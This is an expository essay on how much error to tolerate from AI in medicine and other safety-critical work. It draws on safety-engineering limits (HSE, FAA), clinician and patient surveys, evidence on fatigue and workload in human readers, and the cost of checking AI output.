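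Some errors stay hidden until a second one exposes them. An aircraft's backup system can fail without any warning light, and the failure can go unnoticed for weeks, causing no harm until the main system fails too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this a latent failure. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance for makers of large aircraft, the FAA says they must eliminate dangerous latent failures as far as is practical. An AI's confident errors can also stay hidden, and 17 of 22 participants in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were concerned about them.

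The chance of catching an error also depends on the user. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, modelled the final error rate as the AI's error rate multiplied by the nurse's reliance on it. To keep errors below 10%, an AI would need to be about 89% accurate for a novice doing complex work and roughly 81% accurate for a nurse with ten years' experience doing simple work. These figures are only illustrative, because the data on reliance came from members of the public predicting the results of speed dates. Tajima also assumed the effect of experience instead of measuring it, and assumed that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Still, it seems right that an AI accurate enough for one ward may not be accurate enough for another.

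Catching an error helps only if there is still time to correct it. A system that watches for people in front of a train may miss someone in one camera image and detect them in the next, or it may keep missing them until the train can no longer stop in time. Participants in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) judged misses less harshly when they lasted for only a couple of images. Their ratings were also 28.8 points lower for an AI with plausible misses than for a perfect one, and another 12.3 points lower if the misses were implausible. These ratings are opinions about the AI, though, and even a brief miss can kill someone if it happens at the wrong moment.

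The expected-harm formula gives fifty separate deaths the same weight as one accident that kills fifty people, but regulators treat them differently. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes a limit for major industrial sites. Under that limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, that frequency amounts to an average of only one death per century. An AI system can similarly turn scattered errors into concentrated ones. A hundred radiologists will usually have different blind spots, but a faulty update to an AI that serves a hundred hospitals gives all of them the same blind spot at once. Two of the women in Stockholm raised this point.

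Whether an error is tolerable also depends on who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it. Gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million per year in Britain in the late 1990s, which was low enough for HSE to call the average risk broadly acceptable. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and exposing their tenants, often young people, to the risk. A hospital that uses an AI to save money is in a similar position to those landlords if its patients bear the harm from extra misses and don't know about the change. Its position is much better if the savings pay for faster treatment and patients know how the hospital reads their scans.

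### How safety engineers set limits in advance

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much risk to accept before anyone gets hurt. HSE divides risks into three regions. At the top are unacceptable risks, which it would rule out whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. At the bottom are broadly acceptable ones, which are comparable to the risks people ignore in daily life. Between them lies the tolerable region, where people put up with a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided that somebody has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time. For the risk of death, the suggested boundaries are:

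| Boundary | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for the public, when others impose the risk | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both | Below about 1 in 1 million |

"Tolerable" is therefore a weaker word than "acceptable". COMARE (2025), a British committee that advises on radiation and health, makes the same distinction and cites an early suggestion that the public might accept an imposed risk only once it fell to between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year.

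The upper limits rarely affect decisions, because the risks even in dangerous industries are far below them. In 1999/2000, about one in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related work was killed on the job, and about one in 21,000 in construction. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the requirement to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the definition, which goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, an employer has to take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

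Under HSE's framework, a safety measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. The framework does not guarantee zero risk, which HSE concedes is "an uncomfortable thought for many people". HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing the framework without changing the principles, and the framework is central to the decisions of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator.

Aviation ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. The FAA uses these classes for aircraft systems:

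| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

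In this scheme, a failure counts as severe partly because it leaves the crew unable to deal with it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

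No manufacturer can confirm such a number through flight tests, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA therefore uses the figures to supplement engineering judgement, and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

That rule would be useful for AI. A hospital that has the same model read every scan twice has only one safeguard by the FAA's standard, because whatever caused an error on the first reading is likely to cause it again on the second. The numerical targets would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but an AI's performance can shift when the equipment or the patients change, as it did at the two London screening services. The FAA already has a comparable problem with complex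 software, so it asks manufacturers for evidence that they developed the software in a disciplined way, as well as for calculations.

### Who should strike the balance

People set all these limits in advance, when they have time to think. Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, defends that arrangement for war in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Soldiers may have a report that links a threat to a white van, then see a white van that could be carrying explosives or a family, with only weak signs to tell them which. Whoever decides has to weigh the risk of letting an attacker through against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro argues that this trade-off "must be a prior decision" based on military doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law. Frightened, tired operators with seconds to act will make it inconsistently.

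Santoro answers the usual objection, that every battlefield is different, by arguing that if a situation is too new for a system trained on a lot of operational data, there is little reason to expect one stressed person to do better. This is only partly convincing, because the person may see something that the sensors don't record, such as children climbing out of a van. But Santoro is writing about operators who have no more information than the system. He also wants people to keep watching for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong.

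The action threshold depends on how much weight an organisation gives to a miss and to a false alarm, which is a policy decision it can make beforehand. The probability that this particular van is dangerous depends on evidence, some of which may arrive only at the last moment. The organisation could therefore let an operator revise the probability but not the weight given to civilian deaths. In practice people under pressure will blur the two, but the organisation can at least ask them afterwards which one they changed.

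Limits set in advance also need to allow for emergencies. HSE accepts that rescuers may briefly have to take otherwise intolerable risks to save lives.

### What patients and professionals say they would accept

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, surveyed members and subscribers of a British charity about macular disease, which affects the retina and can destroy central vision. Patients with one form of it need regular scans, which are used to decide whether they should have more injections. The 181 people who completed the task ranked 13 imaginary services from best to worst. The services differed in four ways, and the rankings showed how much each difference mattered to respondents.

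| Feature of the service | Options | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second reader to check the result | None, human or AI | 33.6% |
| Time to result | One, two or four days | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human or AI | 10.9% |

Who read the scan first made almost no difference on average, but having a checker mattered a great deal. A human checker scored only slightly higher than an AI one (0.90 against 0.74), while having no checker scored −1.65. Adding a human checker raised a service's average score by more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did. This preference is sensible if patients expect a checker to catch errors, since a caught error does less harm.

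Respondents were more cautious about AI in their written comments. Perhaps the most frequent comment was that AI should assist and a human should make the final decision, and a consistent minority thought that only humans should make decisions about humans. Those who said they knew most about AI liked an AI checker least. The sample is a weak guide to patients in general because people chose to take part, only 48% of those who began finished, and many found the ranking difficult. The survey offered a single error rate, so it can't show whether these patients would accept more false alarms to avoid a miss.

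Professionals tend to tolerate fewer errors from AI than from each other. Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff at a Copenhagen radiology department how often people and AI models could acceptably be wrong about knee arthritis. The 44 respondents in the analysis, including radiologists and secretaries, would accept an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests against experts, human readers had been wrong in 10% to 14% of cases and an AI model for the task in 13%. The staff's average limit for AI would therefore have ruled out a system about as accurate as the human readers.

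Specialists in Australia and New Zealand set a similarly high standard for AI. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) surveyed 632 of them in 2019. An AI for screening should be better than the average specialist, according to 64%, and 80% said the same of an AI that helps specialists to diagnose. Five years later, in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) put a similar question to 122 Australian dermatologists. The AI should be at least as good as the best dermatologist according to 52% when it helps with diagnosis, and according to 38% when non-specialists use it to screen for melanoma. Both surveys had low response rates, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

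Both groups were stricter about the tool that a specialist would supervise, which is surprising because the user is less likely to notice an error in screening. Perhaps they were thinking about usefulness rather than safety. An expert gains little from a second opinion that is worse than her own, while a screening nurse could gain a lot from an AI of average ability.

These attitudes may partly reflect a general tendency to judge machine errors more harshly than human ones. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that this tendency doesn't depend on how serious the error is. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) found that people require more accuracy from AI at work than in private, and that this gap is robust. It does not establish why, but plausible reasons include accountability to others at work and a greater willingness to experiment at home.

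### Should AI have to meet a stricter standard?

Several of the conditions above give grounds for holding AI to a lower error rate. A single fault can affect everyone who uses the system, and its errors may be harder to notice. People often know less about how a new system will behave, and HSE asks for stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm is irreversible. ALARP adds another, less discussed reason. Retraining a thousand doctors to avoid one kind of mistake is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can fix a model and send the fix to every hospital. If improvement costs little for each patient it helps, more improvement is reasonably practicable.

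Whether these reasons apply depends on the particular system and job, and sometimes none of them does. For the knee X-rays in Copenhagen, the stakes were low, specialists read the images later, and the hospital could have stopped using the AI at any time. It is hard to see what would justify demanding nearly half the human error rate there. Lenskjold and colleagues go further and ask whether a slightly less accurate AI might be worth having if it freed radiologists for harder work. They conclude that AI need not always have a lower error rate, provided that it keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

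A strict standard can do harm too. If a clinic rejects an AI because it falls short of the best dermatologist, patients see whoever is available instead, perhaps after a long wait. The clinic has to compare the expected loss from using the AI with the expected loss from that alternative.

Public dislike of machine errors is a less straightforward reason for adding a margin. HSE puts a higher value on preventing deaths from risks that people particularly dread, so a regulator could treat distrust of AI in the same way. This could be justified where distrust itself does harm, for example if women stopped attending screening. But the women in Stockholm said they would keep attending. A regulator who added a margin for unease on top of one for correlated errors might also be counting the same worry twice.

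### Harms without a price, and averages that hide people

To choose between Reader A and Reader B by expected loss, it is often enough to know whether a miss is far more or far less than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The hospital does not need to say exactly how many biopsies are as bad as one death, which many people will object that nobody can do. A hospital that chooses Reader B over Reader A has already acted as if the ratio were below 15, whether or not anybody said so, and the calculation makes that judgement explicit.

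When regulators put a monetary value on preventing a death, they are pricing small reductions in risk. In 2001, HSE used a value of about £1 million and stressed that this was not the value of anyone's life. If a measure lowers the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death on average, and £1 million comes to £10 per person.

The objection is still right about some cases. Pure cost–benefit reasoning sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing a few people to any danger. HSE gives this as a reason not to rely on it alone. HSE's own upper limit rests on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and costs and benefits count mainly below that limit. Some activities are banned outright. For example, young people may not do certain jobs with high exposure to lead, largely for ethical reasons.

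An upper limit also helps when an average hides which patients are harmed. Reader A finds 90 of the 100 diseased patients. That could be 90% of every group, or all 90 patients in the majority and none of the 10 in a minority whose scans look different. The sensitivity, error rate and net benefit would be the same in both cases. A hospital can guard against this by setting a minimum sensitivity for each group as well as overall, and rejecting any reader who falls below the minimum for any group, however high the overall figure.

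Getting enough cases is difficult. With only 10 diseased patients in a group, a reader with a true sensitivity of 90% will miss two or more about a quarter of the time. A hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals, or wait for more cases, before it could tell whether the misses were due to chance or the reader performs poorly on that group.

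## How fatigue and workload change human error

Readers A and B had the same sensitivity and specificity on every scan, but real people's performance varies. The usual explanation is fatigue, a fall in performance caused by lost sleep, long hours or accumulated work, but the word covers several conditions with different effects. Errors may increase for a doctor who has been awake for 26 hours, an airport screener in the fortieth minute of watching bags, a nurse with twice the usual number of patients and a judge hearing the thirtieth case of the day. These people probably won't all make the same kinds of error, and a nap won't help all of them.

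| Condition | Errors to expect | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Lapses of attention, forgotten steps, muddled reasoning | Sleep |
| Time on task | More misses of rare signals | A short break or a change of task |
| High workload | Skipped checks, shortcuts and lost information, even in a rested person | Fewer cases per person |
| Repeated choices ("decision fatigue") | A drift towards the easy or default answer, which may produce misses or false alarms | A break or fewer decisions |

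These conditions often occur together. An intern at the end of a 24-hour shift has slept too little, worked too long and made many decisions, so researchers can't easily tell which of these caused an error. Time on task is the condition people most often confuse with tiredness. It produces the vigilance decrement, a decline in noticing rare signals during continuous monitoring. *Readability Research* (2021) describes this decline as a separate effect from fatigue. A well-rested person can experience it within an hour.

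It also matters whether a tired reader sees less or has merely become more reluctant to raise the alarm. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. If d′ falls, the reader has become worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. If d′ stays the same while sensitivity falls and specificity rises, the reader has only raised the threshold for acting. A higher threshold causes more misses and fewer false alarms, and may or may not do more harm overall.

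### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then asked air force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They got worse at this after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30-minute shifts. Some rules still follow this research, such as those that give airport staff who check baggage scans a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

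Nearly all the later evidence comes from laboratories. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of which examined it in real work. Their study covered 360 mammogram readers and more than a million women at 46 English screening centres. They tracked each reader's decisions against the number of cases read since the last break of at least 20 minutes.

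| Cases since last break | Women flagged for recall | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Over a session, the readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the false-alarm rates at the start and end of a session would be 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Recall rates fell over the session for both first and second readers, even though half of the second readers in the trial worked through the cases in reverse order, so the fall was not simply due to healthier women being at the end.

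If readers miss more cancers late in a session, two people who read in the same order will be at their worst on the same women, and their errors will be correlated. The trial reversed one reader's order to avoid this. The change should have helped the pair find more cancers, but it made no difference.

Norwegian screening data show a small decline in sensitivity as radiologists work through a batch. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*. Unadjusted sensitivity fell from 93.2% for the first three cases in a batch to 83.7% after the 66th, but the first three contained unusually many cancers, probably because colleagues had warned the readers about suspicious images. After excluding these cases and adjusting for the time of day, the team estimated a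 sensitivity of 88.6% at the tenth case and 85.9% at the 150th. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%.

Those figures give a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.82 at the 150th. The Norwegian radiologists were therefore about as good as before at telling cancers from healthy breasts, and had become more reluctant to flag anyone. With about five cancers per 1,000 readings, the change means one extra miss for roughly every 80 false alarms avoided. Whether a screening service should worry about this depends on whether it thinks a miss is more than 80 times as bad. (The sensitivity figures count only cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, so they are too high at both points.)

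Laboratory studies have found much larger changes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which about half the images were abnormal. Sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over the course of 100 chest CT scans and by eight points over the course of 100 chest X-rays. In sessions of only 27 mammograms, sensitivity rose by 15 points and specificity by eight, so the readers seem to have been warming up.

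One likely reason for the difference is that a radar blip disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished. Screening readers can also take a break when they feel tired, so the English data are weak evidence of what would happen if a manager made everyone continue. Workload also matters. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners found limited evidence of a decline at low and medium rates of work, but a clear decline when the bags came quickly.

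### A fall from 78% to 66%

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming drop in radiologists' recall, from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings of mammogram films. "Recall" can mean sensitivity, as in machine learning, or calling a woman back, as in breast screening. Here it seems to mean sensitivity, because the paper's graph is labelled "correct recall rate".

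Zhang and colleagues credit the figures to Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997). That paper analysed a British scheme in which radiologists tested themselves on a set of films. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the set as 120 cases, about a third of them cancerous, and report only a trend towards more misses and fewer false alarms. Cowley and Gale themselves concluded that performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes.

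The 12-point fall may therefore be accurate for people reading test films in the 1990s, but it is a poor estimate for screening today, where cancers are rare and the images are digital. The Norwegian radiologists lost less than two points between the 10th and 100th case. The order of the films could also matter. In one of the six laboratory studies, everyone read 30 easy X-rays and then 30 hard ones, so an analyst who ignored the order would have mistaken the effect of harder cases for tiredness.

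### Is the late morning a tired time?

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) as evidence that experts' performance drifts. In that study, 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms at workshops, and their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The full results look less like fatigue building up over a working day than these two figures do.

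| Time of reading | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 8 to 10 a.m. | 82.74% |
| 10 a.m. to noon | 71.70% |
| 2 to 4 p.m. | 81.39% |
| 4 to 6 p.m. | 73.95% |

The radiologists did almost ten points better at three in the afternoon than at eleven in the morning, the opposite of what we would expect if tiredness simply built up over the day. Their sensitivity to lesions did not vary significantly. The pattern might reflect time since a break, if a new session began after lunch, but that would mean these radiologists raised more false alarms as a session went on, while those in English screening raised fewer. Radiologists were also not randomly assigned to hours, so the late-morning group may have been different people from the afternoon group.

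Alshabibi's team suggested that late-morning readers had lowered their threshold and would call an image positive if they had any doubt about it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the team had not specifically examined fatigue. A change of threshold seems to describe the result best, but the cause of the change is unknown.

Other studies differ even on the direction of the effect. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) describes how less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day when reading three-dimensional mammograms, while those with more than five years' experience did not. In Norway, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as the day went on. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011) found no effect on accuracy. In *The time course of cancer detection performance*, Taylor-Phillips,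 Clarke and colleagues plotted recall rates for four British readers and found a different pattern for each. An average over many readers could hide such differences.

Comparing the same kind of work before and after a long day is a better test. In a study of fracture detection reported by AuntMinnie, radiologists' accuracy showed a small but real drop after about eight hours, from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huhtanen's *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant rise in errors on evening or night shifts overall, although residents (doctors in specialist training) made more at night. Time of day is at best a rough guide to how tired someone is, and *Fatigue in radiology* notes that very little research connects direct measures of fatigue with error rates.

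### Shorter shifts and heavier workloads

The strongest evidence that long hours cause errors comes from a hospital trial. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, compared two schedules for interns in intensive care. On the traditional one, every other shift lasted 24 hours or more. The other had no such shifts and fewer hours per week. A serious error meant one that caused harm or could easily have done so. American Medical News (2004) gives the rates per 1,000 patient-days:

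| | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All serious errors | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Medication | 99.7 | 82.5 |
| Diagnosis | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| Procedures | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Other | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Errors intercepted in time | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Preventable injuries | 20.9 | 16.5 |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the shorter one. Diagnostic errors made up about one in seven serious errors under the traditional schedule but accounted for more than two-fifths of the reduction. Colleagues intercepted just over half of the serious errors under both schedules, so the improvement came mainly from better-rested interns making fewer errors. The trial took place at a single hospital, and the interns necessarily knew which schedule they were on.

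Sixteen years later, a larger trial known as ROSTERS appeared to show the opposite. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which several children's intensive care units tried two schedules in random order. Residents worked shifts of 24 hours or more on one schedule, and day and night shifts of at most 16 hours on the other. They made 1.53 times as many serious errors on the shorter shifts, according to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, a set of recommendations on intensive care staffing in France.

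The residents on shorter shifts slept more and did better on tests of alertness, but each also had more patients. Units that already had the highest workloads did worst under the new schedule. One unit had started with four or five patients per resident and another with ten, and the investigator Charles Czeisler said adding 25% to a load of ten brings a unit "to a breaking point" (Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers of patients per doctor*). The 2004 trial had kept the workload constant.

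When the ROSTERS team adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the difference between the schedules disappeared, which makes workload the most likely explanation. But the trial randomised schedules, not workloads, so the adjustment is weaker evidence than the main result. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, during which information can get lost. The adjusted comparison showed no benefit from shorter shifts, so it does not confirm the 2004 result. The investigators, quoted by Peck, blamed excessive hours, excessive workloads and poor handovers, and wanted future trials to address all three together.

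Other trials also raise doubts about the effect of shift length alone. One, cited in the French guidelines, compared 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules in intensive care and found no difference in harm to patients. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* reviews fourteen studies of residents' own alertness and safety. In one, emergency doctors showed cognitive changes after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night. In several others, residents on long and short shifts were about equally sleepy, perhaps because people don't always sleep when they have time to.

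Surveys suggest much larger effects, but they depend on doctors judging themselves. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* used 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 American interns. The odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high in months with one to four very long shifts as in months with none, and 7.5 times as high in months with five or more. The study sensibly compared each intern with himself or herself, but an intern who has just worked five such shifts is also more likely to blame an error on tiredness. In *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours*, a survey of 661 residents, the odds of reporting an error were 1.66 times as high among those who slept less than six hours.

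Severe sleep loss probably leads doctors to make more mistakes, particularly in diagnosis. But a hospital can cancel the benefit of rest by giving each rested doctor too much work.

### Parole judges and decision fatigue

People often cite judges as proof that repeated choices wear down even experts. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges ruled for the prisoner in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none at the end. After a food break, the figure returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

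Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that their result persisted after they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the end of the session with short cases that end in unfavourable rulings. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. The size of the effect is also suspicious, because if hunger or tiredness changed decisions that much, it would be hard to overlook in ordinary life.

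Even if the effect is real, it is a change in the judges' leniency, not necessarily in their accuracy. A refusal at the end of a session is an error only if that prisoner should have gone free, which nobody measured. If similar prisoners did get different decisions, some must have been wrong, but the tired judges could have been right.

Healthcare offers a better test of decision fatigue. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nurses' judgements of how urgently telephone callers needed care did not shift as decision fatigue predicts. These nurses have little control over the order of their calls, so the study avoids the main objection to the parole study. The result doesn't rule out an effect in other jobs, and it doesn't show how missing a night's sleep affects nurses' judgement.

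Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that suspicion scores in 35,004 scan reports by 26 radiologists were slightly higher later in the day, by roughly a twentieth of a point over ten hours if the trend was steady. The team called the effect small, and patients scanned in the afternoon may have differed from those scanned in the morning. It is also unclear whether decision fatigue predicts higher scores. A judge's default is to refuse parole, but a radiologist's default could be to call a scan normal or to call it suspicious to be safe. Unless researchers specify the default beforehand, they can count a drift in either direction as support for decision fatigue.

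The evidence that decision fatigue increases error is therefore much weaker than the evidence that sleep loss or overwork does. It would be a mistake to hand parole decisions to a machine because of a study of how eight judges ruled before lunch.

### What this does to the comparison with AI

Rested volunteers usually do better than exhausted staff, so a human benchmark based on rested volunteers understates the errors of the night shift. A benchmark from the worst hour overstates human error because it includes errors that better staffing would prevent. Suppose an AI doing the interns' work made 115 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days. It would look safer than the interns on the old schedule, who made 136, but more dangerous than the interns on the new one, who made 100.

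The test setting can affect radiologists' specificity more than the time of day does. Radiologists in Alshabibi's study had specificities between 72% and 83% at workshops, while readers in English screening had specificities of 95% to 97%. An AI with 90% specificity would do better than the workshop readers at any time of day, but worse than the screening readers at any point in a session. The AI's specificity would probably also differ between the two settings.

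AI does not tire, so it processes the 200th scan the same way as the first. But a hospital may see sicker patients at night and use portable scanners for more of them, and an AI that is less accurate on such images will then make more errors.

An AI's errors can also be more persistent than a person's. A tired doctor who overlooks a faint fracture at 4 a.m. might well see it later that morning, but an AI that overlooks that kind of fracture will probably do so at any hour. Consistent errors are easier to study, though. If a hospital finds that its AI misses wrist fractures, it can have a person check every wrist image, whereas it can't predict which fracture a tired doctor will overlook.

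### Tired people, AI and the alternatives

People who argue for using AI because tired humans make errors are comparing the AI with the worst arrangement available. A hospital can also employ more people, let them rest or postpone the case until morning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors get 4% of cases wrong by day and 8% at the end of a long night, that a properly staffed night team would get 5% wrong, and that an AI gets 6% wrong at all hours. Let *H* be the average harm from an error, assumed to be the same for all four.

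| Option for a case that arrives at night | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Tired doctor | 0.08 × *H* |
| AI | 0.06 × *H* |
| Properly staffed night team | 0.05 × *H* |
| Rested doctor in the morning | 0.04 × *H*, plus the harm from waiting |

The AI is better than the tired doctor but worse than the properly staffed team. Waiting for the team is better than using the AI if the delay does less harm than 0.02 × *H*. A delay of a few hours makes no difference for a routine screening mammogram but could be disastrous for a suspected stroke.

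More staff cost money, and in some places there is nobody to hire, so an AI may be the best option available to a hospital. But staff are often exhausted because of how somebody chose to schedule their work. The US, for example, again allows first-year residents to work up to 24 hours in a row, after several years with a lower limit (Medical Xpress, 2022). If a hospital works its doctors for 24 hours and then cites their errors as a reason to buy an AI, it should at least work out what shorter shifts would have cost.

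ROSTERS shows the risk of giving doctors more rest without enough staff to cover the work, and the same risk applies when AI takes over some of that work. An AI that reads the simple scans could give a tired department time to recover, but if managers respond by giving each doctor a quarter more patients, the errors of an overloaded unit may return. A hospital could instead send doctors fewer cases as the night goes on, an idea that Zhang's and Mou's teams have tested mainly on simulated experts. Asking a tired doctor to watch the AI is less clearly an improvement, since looking for rare errors in a long run of correct answers is itself a vigilance task.

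The argument for AI is strongest when a case can't wait and no rested person is available. Even then, a specialist can often reread the scan in the morning, which limits the harm from errors that can still be reversed.

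## What checking AI output costs, and when it pays

A specialist who rereads the night's scans in the morning will catch some of the errors, but this takes up part of her day. Verification cost is the time, money and attention needed to find out whether an output is right. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check detects. A check with a low verification cost and a catch rate near 100% is almost always worth making. Many checks of AI output are slow and miss a lot, so an organisation has to work out which ones are worth making.

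### Doing, checking and correcting

The time needed to check AI output is separate from the time needed to do the task and the time needed to correct an error once it is found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor takes ten minutes to write a discharge letter. An AI drafts one in seconds, the doctor spends four minutes comparing it with the patient's notes, and one draft in five needs another six minutes of rewriting. She then averages 5.2 minutes per letter, so the AI saves her almost half her time. If the notes are long and the comparison takes nine minutes, her average rises to 10.2 minutes, and she would do slightly better to write the letters herself. A faster AI would not change either result, because drafting already takes only seconds.

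In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying what the AI should do, splitting up the task, checking the output and correcting it. In Liang's model, each part grows with the size of the task. A more capable AI reduces the effort per page, but twice as many pages still take about twice the effort. Checking is an exception when a machine can do it, as with software that has a good set of tests. Liang assumed the amounts of effort in the simulations and did not measure them, so the model is an argument about how checking grows and does not estimate how much effort it takes.

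Long tasks add to the burden. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. By Liang's formula, a person would have to check after every 22 steps to keep each unchecked stretch at least 80% reliable. Liang concludes that human effort stays proportional to the length of the task. That is correct, but the formula also shows how fast the effort per step can fall: at 99.9% reliability, the person can wait 223 steps. (All this assumes that errors strike independently and that the agent never notices its own.)

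### Cheap checks and checks that repeat the work

Finding a court ruling that supports an argument can take a lawyer an afternoon, but checking that a cited ruling exists takes a minute or two. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, one of the plaintiff's lawyers wrote and another signed a 2023 filing that cited rulings ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the rulings, and the judge fined the plaintiff's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A quick search of a legal database would have exposed the invented rulings before the filing.

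The same search would not have caught a real ruling that fails to support the argument. A lawyer has to read the ruling to catch that, and she has to redo much of the research to find out whether the filing overlooks a more important one. How much work it takes to check a legal brief therefore depends on which errors she is looking for, and omissions are usually the hardest to find. A doctor who checks an AI's summary of a patient's history has the same difficulty. She can compare each sentence with the record fairly quickly, but she has to read the whole record to discover what the summary leaves out.

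Checking some AI outputs takes about as much work as doing the task without AI. If an AI classifies a mammogram as clear, a radiologist can confirm this only by looking at the whole image, as she would have done without the AI. The second reading in UK breast screening is a check of this kind, and it takes about as much skill and time as the first.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

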